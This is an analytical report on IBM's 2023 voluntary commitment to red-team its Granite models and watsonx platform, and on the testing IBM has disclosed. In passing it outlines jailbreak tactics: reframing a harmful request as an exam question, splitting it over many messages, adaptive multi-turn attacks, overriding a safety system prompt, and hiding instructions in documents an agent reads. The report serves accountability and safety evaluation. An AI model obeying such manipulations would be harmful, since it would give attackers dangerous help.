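# IBM's 2023 White House promise to red-team its AI models, and its record with Granite and watsonx

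## What IBM promised and which models the promise covers

IBM is an American technology company that sells software, computing infrastructure and consulting to other organisations. Since 2023 it has released its own generative AI models under the name Granite. Most are small by industry standards and free to download, and IBM designs them for business tasks such as answering customers' questions, extracting data from documents and writing code. IBM also offers them on watsonx, its commercial AI platform, which includes other companies' models and has tools for governing AI models.

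On 12 September 2023 the White House announced that IBM and seven other companies (Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) had signed eight voluntary commitments on AI. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed a slightly different version in July. In the first commitment, IBM promised to red-team its models, meaning that people inside and outside the company would attack them to look for dangerous behaviour. Whether IBM kept that promise for Granite depends partly on what counts as red-teaming and partly on which Granite models the promise covers, which is harder to determine than it first appears.

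### Red-teaming and safety benchmarks

In red-teaming, people or automated tools deliberately attack an AI model to find ways of making it cause harm. An attacker might ask for a poison recipe, get a refusal, and then try again by presenting the request as an exam question or spreading it over ten innocent-looking messages. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it broadly as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often together with its developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, which would rule out internal red-teaming. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticizes the use of the word for every kind of AI testing, when it is one phase of a longer process. IBM's *Testing the limits of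 generative AI* describes red-teaming as simulated attacks both before and after a system goes into use.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. The tester runs the prompts, counts the harmful answers and reports a score. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, and testers can use them to compare models, but they don't include an opponent who adapts.

How much that matters depends on how rare the harm is, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safer one to 1 in 2,000. A tester runs 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and sees no harm. The probability of that clean result for the unsafe model, divided by its probability for the safer one, is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence, so the tester has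 learned very little. If the harm is more common, at 1 prompt in 100 against 1 in 200, a clean run of 458 prompts shifts the odds tenfold toward the safer model.

Testing by an adaptive attacker can give much stronger evidence of safety than this. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. The advantage disappears if the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model. The campaign figures are hypothetical, but the implication for IBM's promise seems sound. A good benchmark score is decent evidence about common failures, such as offensive answers, but weak evidence about rare and catastrophic ones, which may well include help with biological weapons.

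### What the signatories agreed to do

The White House's three-page September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, includes a red-teaming commitment with several duties that an outsider could in principle check.

The commitment requires both internal and external testing. The external testing includes "drawing on independent domain experts", so a general-purpose contractor might not be enough for biological risks, for example. The commitment covers "all major public releases of new models within scope", so testing one model does not satisfy it for the next. The commitment does not explicitly require testing before release, but the White House announcement describes it that way. The sixth commitment, on public reporting, also refers to adversarial testing that evaluates a model's "fitness for deployment". This makes little sense if the testing happens after release, so testing before release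 is the fairer reading.

The signatories then promised to give "significant attention" to five risk areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to develop or acquire
- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone to find or exploit software flaws
- system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems
- self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to make copies of itself
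- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

IBM's version requires attention to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has no such qualifier. IBM's version doesn't specify who judges relevance, so in practice IBM does.

The qualifier may excuse IBM from testing its smallest models for self-replication and weapons risks, but other risks on the list still apply. IBM could reasonably argue that a very small model for sorting invoices has no bearing on radiological weapons. The argument is much weaker for tool use. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0*, IBM's launch article for that generation, emphasises "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, and lists cybersecurity among the subjects of the models' later training.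 IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* promotes the newest generation for software engineering agents that operate a computer's command line. Given these uses, tool use is relevant to Granite, and cyber capability very probably is too. Bias matters for any model that a bank or an employer might use.

Signatories also committed to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures in transparency reports. Under the sixth commitment, those reports should include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

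Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on what they had made public. They caution that a company may have met a commitment without publishing any evidence, because only the sixth commitment requires publication. That caution applies less to red-teaming than they suggest, because the first commitment also includes a pledge to disclose procedures. If IBM thoroughly red-teamed a covered model but published nothing about how it did so, it would have done the testing it promised but broken its pledge to disclose procedures. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, falls under the fourth commitment and doesn't substitute for testing or disclosure.

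### Which Granite models are in scope

A scope clause applies to all eight commitments. In July, it limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Granite would almost certainly have fallen outside this scope, because IBM has not tried to build the most powerful models in the industry. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* presents the choice of efficiency over scale as deliberate.

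The September clause instead covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The comparison is with each signatory's own models, so even a modest Granite model is covered if it is more powerful than IBM's previous best. For a company in IBM's position, this makes the September wording the stricter of the two, even though its qualifier on risk areas is more lenient.

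"Current" has two possible meanings. If it refers to the day of signing, the yardstick is fixed at whatever IBM had in September 2023, and almost every general-purpose Granite language model since then is probably covered. If it refers to the day of each new release, the yardstick rises with every generation and only models that set a new IBM best are covered. The second reading is narrower and perhaps more natural. Applied to the main releases, it gives roughly this:

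| Release | Date | Covered, if the yardstick is IBM's previous best? |
|---|---|---|
| First Granite models | Generally available 28 September 2023 | Unclear |
| Granite 3.0 | 21 October 2024 | Yes, at least the strongest model |
| Granite 4.0 | Autumn 2025 | Yes, probably every size |
| Granite 4.1 | 2026, before Granite 4.2 | 30B yes, 8B probably, 3B unclear |
| Granite 4.2 | 25 August 2026 | 30B probably, the others unclear |

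(The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and the usual measure of its size.)

The dates make it unclear whether the promise covered the first Granite models. SiliconANGLE's *IBM debuts Granite series of hardware-efficient language models* (2023) reports that IBM introduced the series on 7 September 2023, five days before the signing. The models became generally available on 28 September, according to IBM (2023). If an announced model was already IBM's "current most advanced" on 12 September, the first Granite did not exceed it and was exempt. If only released models count, the promise may have applied to Granite from the day it became generally available.

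Granite 3.0 is the easiest case because IBM (2024) advertised it as the company's "most advanced family of AI models to date", which nearly matches the wording of the scope clause. Granite 3.2, a February 2025 update, added reasoning and vision, and IBM (2025) cites separate benchmark results for each. It is debatable whether such an update makes a model more powerful "overall" or only better at certain things.

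The clause doesn't limit coverage to the top model in a family, so it may cover all four Granite 4.0 models. The largest, Granite-4.0-H-Small, has 32 billion parameters, of which 9 billion are active at a time. Soule and Bergmann report that even the smallest models in the family significantly outperform the earlier Granite 3.3 8B at less than half its size. If Granite 3.3 8B was the standard for comparison, all four new models passed it on the same day.

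Granite 4.1 shows that the word "overall" does little to settle which of two models is more powerful. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* reports that the 8B model matches or surpasses Granite-4.0-H-Small and lists about ten tests on which it does, but matching a model on some tests and beating it on others may not make it more powerful overall. IBM also describes the 30B model as leading the family on all benchmarks, though some of its own results contradict this. The 8B model scores 83.70 to the 30B model's 75.70 on GSM Symbolic, a test of school-level mathematics, and 82.32 to 71.12 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. Few people would conclude that the smaller model is more powerful, but that judgment depends on which tests matter most, and the White House did not say how to weight them.

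IBM's announcement of Granite 4.2 describes new step-by-step reasoning and further training for agentic tasks but gives no scores against Granite 4.1. In its documentation, *Granite 4.2*, IBM calls the 30B version its "flagship reasoning model" and describes significant gains in mathematics, coding and tool use. The promise therefore probably covers the 30B version, though IBM could dispute this. At the start of December 2026, Granite 4.2 was still the newest family in IBM's public download listing, *Granite 4.2 Language Models*.

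The promise is also harder to apply to specialised models. IBM announced models for speech, vision, document search and screening harmful content as part of the Granite 4.1 release. "Overall more powerful" hardly describes a speech model, which could be IBM's best ever at transcription but useless at everything else, and document search models do not generate text at all. These specialised models are probably exempt, which is a little odd for the vision models, since images can also contain harmful requests.

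How the promise applies to watsonx is even less clear. The headline promise covers "models or systems", and a platform is presumably a system, but the detailed duties apply to new model releases. watsonx also offers other developers' models. The September preamble recognises that companies' responsibilities differ according to their role, but it does not specify the responsibilities of a reseller.

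A workable approach is to hold IBM to the promise for the leading language model of each generation and treat whether it covers other models as arguable. Wang and colleagues similarly assess each company's flagship model, partly because of the September wording, and acknowledge that other models may also be covered.

### Legal status and duration

The promise was never enforceable as a regulation. Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* described the commitments at the time as "not legally binding". Wang and colleagues add that the White House created no mechanism to monitor companies' actions or inform the public about them, and that voluntary measures of this kind carry no penalties. The commitments were not undone when President Biden's subsequent executive order on AI was rescinded.

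The commitments also have no end date. The companies said they intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Two laws are the obvious candidates, and both use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers face the heaviest duties. Under the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, developers must carry out adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

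Granite is well below both thresholds. IBM reports that training Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66×10^23 operations, about an eighteenth of the European threshold. The larger Granite 4.1 30B took an estimated 2.7×10^24, about a quarter of that threshold. This estimate multiplies IBM's published figures of 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (words or parts of words) by six, a common rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter per token. A model of that size would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold.

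On the better reading, neither law, as enacted, replaces the commitment for models of Granite's size, so IBM's promise still stood in late 2026. IBM could argue that the clause refers to regulations covering the same issues, not the same models, and that the European rules on adversarial testing cover the issue. The wording permits this, but it would mean that a law that leaves out Granite had released IBM from testing Granite, and it would let a European statute end a promise made to the American government.

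## IBM's own reports of testing before release

Most of the safety results IBM has published for Granite are benchmark scores. IBM also says its staff red-team the models before release, but describes that work in much less detail. IBM promised to red-team its models, so good benchmark scores alone don't show that it kept the promise.

### The first Granite models

IBM published a technical report on its first Granite models in 2023 and a Japanese translation, IBM Research's *Granite 基盤モデル* (2023). It updated the English edition, IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024), on 31 May 2024. The updated edition's safety results are for the second version of the models, so they don't show how IBM tested the models it released in September 2023.

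The second version came in two variants with 13 billion parameters each. IBM trained the "instruct" variant to carry out business tasks and the "chat" variant to hold helpful and less harmful conversations. IBM reported, under the heading "Model Safety and Red-Teaming", that it tested both on three fixed sets of prompts.

BOLD is a public dataset used to test language models for bias. A model continues the opening of a Wikipedia article about a person, and a classifier rates whether the continuation is more or less favourable than Wikipedia's text. A score of zero means no difference. On 5,559 prompts about gender and race, the chat model scored 0.01 and the instruct model scored −0.26, so the instruct model wrote about people less favourably than Wikipedia did.

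IBM built SocialStigmaQA to test for prejudice, combining 37 question templates with 93 personal attributes to make 3,441 prompts. One prompt is about whether a daughter should keep going on playdates with a friend whose older sibling has facial scars. Adding attributes like this turned 51% of the instruct model's acceptable answers into biased ones. When IBM gave the chat model a system prompt (standing instructions it receives before the user's question), the shift was about 5% or less.

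AttaQ, also IBM's own, consists of adversarial questions about seven kinds of harm. A second AI model rated how harmless each answer was, and IBM converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. IBM Research compared Granite with several other models, including Meta's Llama 2:

| Model | AttaQ without a system prompt | AttaQ with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 13B instruct | 0.395 | None recommended |
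| Granite 13B chat | 0.686 | 0.837 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.709 | 0.869 |

The chat model did clearly better than the Llama model of the same size without a system prompt, and slightly worse with one. But much of its safety came from the prompt, which told it to be cautious and harmless and to follow ethical guidelines. Removing or overriding those instructions would make the model considerably less safe.

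Despite the heading, all three tests are safety benchmarks, and none includes an attacker who adapts after the model refuses. In the same report, IBM acknowledges that benchmarks are "a limited approach for revealing socio-technical harms". The report also lists risks compiled by IBM's AI Ethics Board, including jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and using a model to plan weapons or malware. The testing section has no dedicated test for either risk.

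IBM's examples of the model's risks are not much help. *IBM* (2024), a profile by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), points out that they show the model refusing requests. Examples of successful attacks would have been better evidence that someone had seriously tried to break it.

### Granite 3.0 and the 0.8 threshold

IBM released its next major generation of Granite models in October 2024. The accompanying technical report, *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024), claims "strong safety performance" in its abstract for models intended for business use. In 2025 IBM broke down the 8B model's safety scores in its answers to a 100-question survey from the same Stanford centre, published as Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

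In those answers, IBM also described how it tests a model before release. After 2 to 6 trillion tokens of training, it saves early versions of the model. If they perform well, staff can use them for testing, development and early red-teaming. Training continues until the model reaches its performance target. Staff then complete all final evaluations and red-teaming during an internal testing period. IBM sends the model to launch partners about a week before release. The AI Ethics Board also reviews Granite models and gives feedback before release.

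If IBM follows this process, it meets the promise's requirement for internal red-teaming before release. However, IBM was describing its usual practice, not the testing of a particular model. It didn't say how many people took part, how long they spent, which attacks they tried or what they found.

IBM was more specific about when it would delay a release. Any model must average at least 0.8 on AttaQ across the seven categories, and a lower score holds the release until IBM can improve the model's safety. Granite 3.0 8B passed with these scores:

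| Category | AttaQ score |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Leakage of personal information | 0.81 |
| **Average** | **0.85** |

This is a real commitment, and outsiders can partly check it because IBM has published the AttaQ questions and anyone can download the models. But a rule based on an average can miss a serious weakness in one area. With the other six scores unchanged, the personal-information score could have fallen to 0.47 and the model would still have passed. The score for harmful information, probably the category closest to weapons and hacking, could have fallen to 0.52. A minimum score for each category would have fixed this without extra testing.

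The same problem exists within each category. If IBM still scored answers as it did in the first Granite report, 0.85 is an average harmlessness rating, not the share of answers that were safe. A model could average 0.8 by answering four out of five questions perfectly and giving the worst possible answer to the fifth.

A high AttaQ score may also mean less than it appears to, because IBM wrote the questions, trained the model and ran the test. Part of IBM's synthetic training data was meant to make the model harmless, and Stanford CRFM records that IBM did not measure how far the training data for its Granite 3 models overlapped with the benchmarks it reported. If that data included AttaQ questions or close variants, the model may have learned to handle the test better than it handles unfamiliar attacks. IBM's figures don't show whether this happened. IBM said it would measure the overlap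 for Granite 4.

One of IBM's answers also includes a score of 8.15 for an unnamed model on the AttaQ benchmark, which must be an error because scores range from 0 to 1. If the decimal point is misplaced and the score should be 0.815, the model only narrowly passed.

The threshold also applies only to AttaQ. As IBM describes the rule, a model could score 0.85 on that benchmark, fail badly when staff red-teamed it, and still not trigger a hold. IBM might well delay such a model anyway, but it did not tell Stanford what red-teaming result would lead to a delay.

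### IBM's risk categories and the five areas in the promise

Stanford CRFM asked IBM which risks it considers when it develops and evaluates its models. IBM listed the seven AttaQ categories. They match the five areas in the White House text poorly:

| Area in the promise | Dedicated IBM category |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | None |
| Cyber capabilities | None |
| System interaction and tool use | None |
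| Self-replication | None |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Discrimination |

Some AttaQ questions on harmful information or violence may touch on weapons or hacking. But a single score for harmful information can't show whether a model refuses to help with a pathogen, because the score also counts answers on less dangerous subjects. Tool use and self-replication are even further from what AttaQ measures, because they concern what a model does when it can run software, while AttaQ rates answers to questions.

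IBM had probably considered weapons and cyber risks before leaving them out. Its Ethics Board had already listed both, and Stanford's form included a sample answer in which two of the five risks were cybersecurity and bioweapons design.

One can reasonably argue that these tests matter less for Granite. A small model contains less information than a large one and makes more mistakes in long, technical tasks, so it would probably add little to what an attacker could get from a search engine or a more capable free model. Most business users also work through their employer's software, which can restrict what they ask and what the model can do. Testing for biological risks requires scarce specialists, who may be more useful testing the most powerful models. The promise's relevance qualifier leaves room for this argument.

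In its answers to Stanford, IBM says it has no way of detecting text written by Granite, "given Granite's focus on small language models used in lower-risk applications and tasks". It doesn't give this focus as a reason for leaving out weapons or cyber tests.

The argument is fairly convincing for biological and radiological weapons, at least for the earlier models, but it gets weaker as Granite improves. IBM reports that Granite 4.2 30B solves 57% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and 29% of the tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, which tests using a computer's command line. A model that can fix faults in code may also be able to help someone exploit them. The same model scores 66% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, though answering exam questions is very different from helping someone make a weapon.

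IBM also can't rely on the safeguards of a typical business customer, because anyone can download Granite and run it without them. IBM releases Granite under the Apache 2.0 licence and places no restrictions on how people use the downloaded models. Its watsonx terms forbid customers to generate malware, but they don't apply to someone who runs Granite on their own computer.

IBM told Stanford CRFM that it had signed two other commitments that bear on these risks, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Companies agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. The AttaQ rule is a threshold, but it mostly covers everyday harmful content, so it would not be a good way to meet that commitment.

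### Red-teaming with ARES and the newer models

IBM makes its clearest claim about red-teaming on its website, in *Granite trust, safety and security*. It says Granite language models undergo "single-shot and adaptive multi-turn red teaming" with ARES, an open-source tool from IBM Research. A single-shot attack is one message designed to get a harmful answer. In an adaptive multi-turn attack, the attacker continues the conversation and changes tactics in response to the model's answers. This is red-teaming in the full sense and addresses AttaQ's main limitation.

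The claim is about Granite language models in general. It gives no dates or results, and it doesn't name the testers or the risks they looked for. It is evidence that IBM has a suitable tool and says it uses it, but an outsider can't tell how thoroughly IBM attacked any particular release. ARES and Granite are both free to download, so other people can run similar attacks and find out how well a model resists them, but not whether IBM ran the same tests before release.

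IBM's published material on Granite 4.2 puts much more emphasis on what the models can do. The comparison table on IBM's website covers nine benchmarks, including software engineering, mathematics and following instructions, but no safety tests. IBM refers readers to a technical blog for further results. According to the model description in IBM's *granite 4.2 8b*, the last phase of training adjusts the model's safety, helpfulness and conversational quality. This training is a safety measure, but only a test could show how well it worked.

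IBM also used data from its internal red-teaming to train Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. This is indirect evidence that the red-teaming took place, but it doesn't show which Granite models staff attacked or how often the attacks succeeded.

IBM reports that 0.03% of attacks, or 3 in 10,000, succeeded with Granite Guardian switched on. That is impressive if the attacks were strong and varied, but much less so if they were mostly well-known tricks that the filter had learned to recognise. Knowing how often the same attacks succeeded with Guardian switched off would help to show which is closer to the truth.

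The figure also measures two models working together, Granite and the filter. The promise applies to new model releases, and many people will run Granite without the filter. Stanford CRFM records that IBM advises developers to use guardrails with Granite or any other model. The advice is sensible, but IBM can't enforce it once people have downloaded the model.

### watsonx

Much of what IBM publishes about responsible AI on watsonx is meant to help customers manage their own risks. IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* has chapters on the AI Risk Atlas (IBM's catalogue of AI risks), Granite Guardian, and the company's safety and alignment work. IBM told Stanford CRFM that the guide is specifically for people who build on or use the models. A bank can use the Atlas to identify what might go wrong with an AI model, but the Atlas isn't evidence that IBM tested Granite for each risk in it.

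On watsonx, customers can turn on filters for hateful language and personal information, and can use Granite Guardian to catch harmful content and jailbreak attempts. They can also monitor a model's inputs and outputs with watsonx.governance, IBM's product for overseeing AI models. IBM doesn't monitor or log the prompts and answers on watsonx. This is good for customers' privacy, but IBM won't learn about most successful attacks unless someone reports them, so testing before release matters more.

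IBM also encourages customers who have trained Granite further on their own data to red-team the resulting model themselves. This is reasonable, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards and IBM can't test a version it has never seen. But customers' testing doesn't reduce IBM's duty to test the original model.

As IBM describes it, the rule requiring a score of 0.8 on AttaQ applies only when a model is released, so IBM doesn't have to withdraw an older model that would now fail. IBM's documentation for watsonx lists Granite 3.3, released in April 2025, alongside older models that include the second version of Granite 13B instruct, which scored 0.395. IBM may have adopted the threshold after it released the older model, and the scoring may have changed since.

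Little evidence suggests that IBM red-teamed watsonx as a whole. The red-teaming it describes to Stanford and on its website was done on Granite models. Attacking the platform would be a different exercise, in which a tester might, for example, hide instructions in a document that a customer's AI agent will read and see whether the agent then misuses the software it controls. Such a test would be well within the spirit of the promise.

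IBM has published some safety results for other companies' models. When it tested the early Granite models on AttaQ, it ran the same questions on Llama 2 and other models, using prompt templates for what IBM Research calls "the models within the Watson.X environment". This suggests IBM had benchmarked at least some of the outside models it offered to customers. It did so to compare them with Granite, and the results don't show that it red-teamed them or required a minimum score before putting them on the platform.

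## Outside testers that IBM hired or invited

The 2023 commitment requires both internal and external red-teaming, and IBM has named two companies it paid for the external part. It has also offered rewards to hackers who can break Granite and hired an auditor to certify how it manages AI development. Only the two companies' testing, as IBM describes it, clearly counts as red-teaming before release, and very little about it is public.

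### The two paid testers

In its 2025 answers to Stanford CRFM, IBM said it paid Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, two AI security companies, to red-team "select Granite models prior to release". Robust Intelligence supplied an automated red-teaming tool, and HiddenLayer attacked Granite's vision model by hand. IBM gave both firms early access through an API, which let them send prompts to a model without having a copy of it.

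IBM's Responsible Use Guide, written around the release of Granite 3.0, also says that an outside company did "algorithmic red teaming" of Granite models, including the new 2B and 8B versions. The guide doesn't name the company, but it was probably Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought in October 2024 and describes as known for algorithmic red-teaming. HiddenLayer also worked for IBM, but its work was manual.

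Granite Vision Team's *Granite Vision* (2025) describes a small vision model with a language component of 2 billion parameters, designed mainly to read business documents such as tables, charts and diagrams. IBM didn't tell Stanford which version HiddenLayer tested.

Neither IBM nor the two firms appear to have published the firms' findings on Granite. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it has "no control over the results" and that both firms send them directly to IBM. This suggests that IBM can't change the firms' conclusions, but it doesn't make clear whether the firms are free to publish them. Stanford's form included a sample answer describing a stronger arrangement, in which the evaluator METR took no payment and decided for itself whether to release its results.

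The secrecy is a bigger problem than the payment, which matters little because companies also pay their financial auditors. IBM could have published how many attacks the firms tried and the success rate in each category without significantly helping attackers.

### Whether a vendor's tool counts as external red-teaming

This depends on who ran the tool, and IBM's statements support either answer. In one answer to Stanford, IBM says the two firms ran the evaluations and reported the results. In the next, it describes Robust Intelligence's contribution only as an "automated red teaming tool". IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says that external partners red-teamed the models, and separately that IBM uses "third-party red-teaming tools".

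The evidence fits external red-teaming by Robust Intelligence better than internal testing by IBM's staff with a licensed tool, because the Responsible Use Guide also says that the outside company did the red-teaming. The testing counts as external if Robust Intelligence's staff chose the attacks, ran them and wrote up the results, even if most of the work was automated.

Cisco's *Security for the Agentic Era* says the company's automated tool tests hundreds of safety and security subcategories in minutes, where a human analyst would need weeks. But unless the tool changes tactics when the model refuses, it has much the same weakness as a safety benchmark. Cisco presents adaptive attacks as a feature of a redesigned version, so the version used on Granite 3.0 may have had a weaker form of them or none.

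HiddenLayer's manual testing is closer to what most people mean by red-teaming, but its human attackers worked on a vision model that the promise probably doesn't cover. The language models, which the promise mainly concerns, seem to have been given the automated test.

### Whether security firms are "independent domain experts"

Both firms are independent of IBM in the sense that IBM doesn't own them, and both specialize in security. HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security* describes a research team with experience in offensive security and a deep understanding of machine learning. Those are the right skills for testing cyber capabilities and tool use, two of the five risk areas in the promise, but they don't include expertise in pathogens or employment discrimination.

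Security firms are worth hiring because someone who can get a model to ignore its safeguards on one subject can usually do it on others. But judging the model's answers can require expertise in the subject. A security tester can see that a model has described how to make a toxic chemical, but it takes a chemist to tell whether the method would work, or whether a harmless-looking answer has supplied the one step an attacker was missing. A specialist in hiring discrimination may notice a pattern in how a model ranks job applicants that a security tester would miss.

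Government institutes are an obvious source of expertise on weapons, but IBM told Stanford CRFM that it doesn't coordinate with governments or AI safety institutes on "post-development evaluations" of Granite. Stanford had asked about testing after deployment, so the answer doesn't quite rule out help before deployment, though IBM mentioned none.

The promise's relevance qualifier might excuse the lack of weapons experts, but it can't easily excuse the lack of experts on bias.

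### What "select" leaves out

The promise applies to every major release within its scope. IBM's word "select" is compatible with this if the company selected the leading model of each generation and skipped only minor ones. The public evidence supports that for Granite 3.0 but not for later generations:

| Release | Outside red-teaming before release |
|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 | Algorithmic red-teaming of the 2B and 8B models, probably before release |
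| Granite's vision model | Manual red-teaming by HiddenLayer, version unknown |
| Granite 4.0 | Possible, since IBM was using both firms in 2025, but not confirmed |
| Granite 4.1 and 4.2 | No outside tester named |

In their launch article for Granite 4.0, Soule and Bergmann mention "extensive internal testing and red-teaming" and the bug bounty, but no outside red-teaming before launch. IBM's trust and safety page, as it appeared in November 2026, credits the company's own ARES tool and names no outside red-teamers. This is weak evidence that the outside testing stopped, because companies leave plenty out of marketing pages. But these pages are meant to persuade customers that Granite is safe, and an independent test of the newest model would have been an obvious thing to mention.

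### The HackerOne bug bounty

HackerOne connects organisations with security researchers who look for flaws in their products. Its bounty programme for Granite offers up to $100,000 in total rewards, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*. IBM told Stanford that this amount covered the programme's first year. For comparison, IBM estimates that building Granite 3 8B cost $10 million.

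The bounty probably began in autumn 2025. IBM had told Stanford it was planning a summer launch to coincide with Granite 4.0. On 4 September, IBM still stated in its reporting policy on HackerOne's site that it did not take part in a bug bounty. On 26 September, it changed the policy to allow limited award programmes run by individual teams. A press release from IBM (2025) in Hong Kong on 10 October linked to the bounty's announcement. HackerOne said in its own announcement that it was assembling the first group of researchers and that testing would begin in the coming weeks.

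Only invited researchers can take part in the programme. IBM told Stanford CRFM that the programme would first cover any harmful answer that gets past Granite Guardian. IBM planned to exclude commonly reported attacks, encourage new ones, and run later campaigns on particular kinds of risk.

The bounty programme initially tests Granite with Guardian switched on. IBM Research argues that businesses should run Granite with guardrails, so there is little use in finding attacks that Guardian already blocks. That makes sense for customers who follow IBM's advice, but it makes the test less informative about Granite itself. The initial scope excludes attacks that defeat Granite but are then caught by Guardian, even though they would work against anyone running the model alone. The bounty could still provide a good independent check on IBM's claim that only 0.03% of attacks succeed with Guardian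 on, because the researchers have a financial reason to find new attacks.

The public can't yet make that check because, by late 2026, about a year after the programme began, neither company appeared to have published how many researchers took part, how many valid attacks they found or how much IBM had paid. By contrast, HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives detailed results for an eight-day contest in which researchers tried to get Anthropic's Claude to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a single jailbreak. Some of these results were embarrassing for Anthropic, but publishing them let outsiders judge how hard people had tried.

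IBM says it will use successful attacks to generate synthetic training data for Granite. This should help later models, but it won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

The bounty is better evidence for IBM's fourth commitment, to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, than for its first. Testing before release can delay or change a model while IBM still has the only copy, but a bounty on a released model comes too late for that. The researchers also choose what to attack, so a year could pass without anyone seriously testing for bias or examining tool use. If they report nothing, Granite may be robust, or the rewards may be too small to interest them.

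IBM could better fulfill the first commitment, with little extra work, by running the successful attacks against each new Granite model before releasing it. IBM has described using the attacks for training, but hasn't said that it uses them as a release test.

### IBM's older route for reporting flaws

Before the bounty, outsiders could report problems with Granite to IBM's product security team, including through HackerOne's site. IBM told Stanford CRFM that harmful answers were in scope if they came from an IBM product used within its terms, but that adversarial attacks and misuse were not. A customer could therefore report an unprovoked insult from Granite, but the rules excluded almost all red-teaming, such as tricking the model into writing malware.

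IBM was not unusual in ruling jailbreaks out of scope. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that they were among the issues AI companies most often excluded.

The written policy was narrower than IBM's description of it. IBM limited the programme to "exploitable security vulnerabilities" and known software flaws, and a racist answer from a model doesn't obviously qualify as either. IBM offered public credit but no money. By September 2026, IBM's *Security vulnerability management* described the reporting process as covering "security and AI vulnerabilities". That is an improvement, although the phrase alone doesn't make clear whether a jailbreak counts.

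Legal protection for researchers has a similar gap. IBM's (2025) safe harbour policy covers good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover someone probing watsonx for biased answers. The gap matters less for people who download Granite and test it on their own computers, since IBM doesn't restrict how they use it.

IBM also asks researchers to wait at least 30 days after a fix is available before they publish. This rule is normal for software, where customers can install a patch. It works less well for a downloadable model, because the fix may be an entirely new version and many people will keep using the old one.

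### Auditors, leaderboards and early partners

Granite's most prominent outside endorsement is its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, after an audit by the certification firm Schellman. Soule and Bergmann describe a months-long external audit of IBM's AI development process, and IBM told Stanford that Schellman had direct access to Granite's training data during the audit.

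The certificate is evidence that IBM has an organised process for developing its models. The audit could also support the 2023 commitment if the auditors checked records of IBM's internal red-teaming, but IBM doesn't say in its public accounts whether Schellman did this. Auditing a process is very different from attacking a model, because a company could document all its testing properly and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

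IBM sometimes makes the certificate sound broader than it is. In the launch article, Soule and Bergmann call the Granite 4.0 models themselves certified and suggest that organisations can use them with confidence "even in high-stakes contexts". IBM's trust page more accurately describes the certificate as applying to the management system for Granite language models. Under IBM's terms for watsonx, which it quoted to Stanford, the service is not intended for high-risk uses as defined in the EU's AI Act. In TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, calls the certification "a major milestone" and praises IBM's transparency and accountability, but she isn't quoted on how well the models resist attack.

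IBM also gave early access to two organisations that run leaderboards, Salesforce and LMSYS Chatbot Arena. It arranges this early testing only "if time permits". Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, which reveals little about whether an attacker can misuse a model. IBM told Stanford CRFM that both organisations share their results with it privately and that it can then decide not to have them published. The published rankings may therefore leave out results IBM didn't like.

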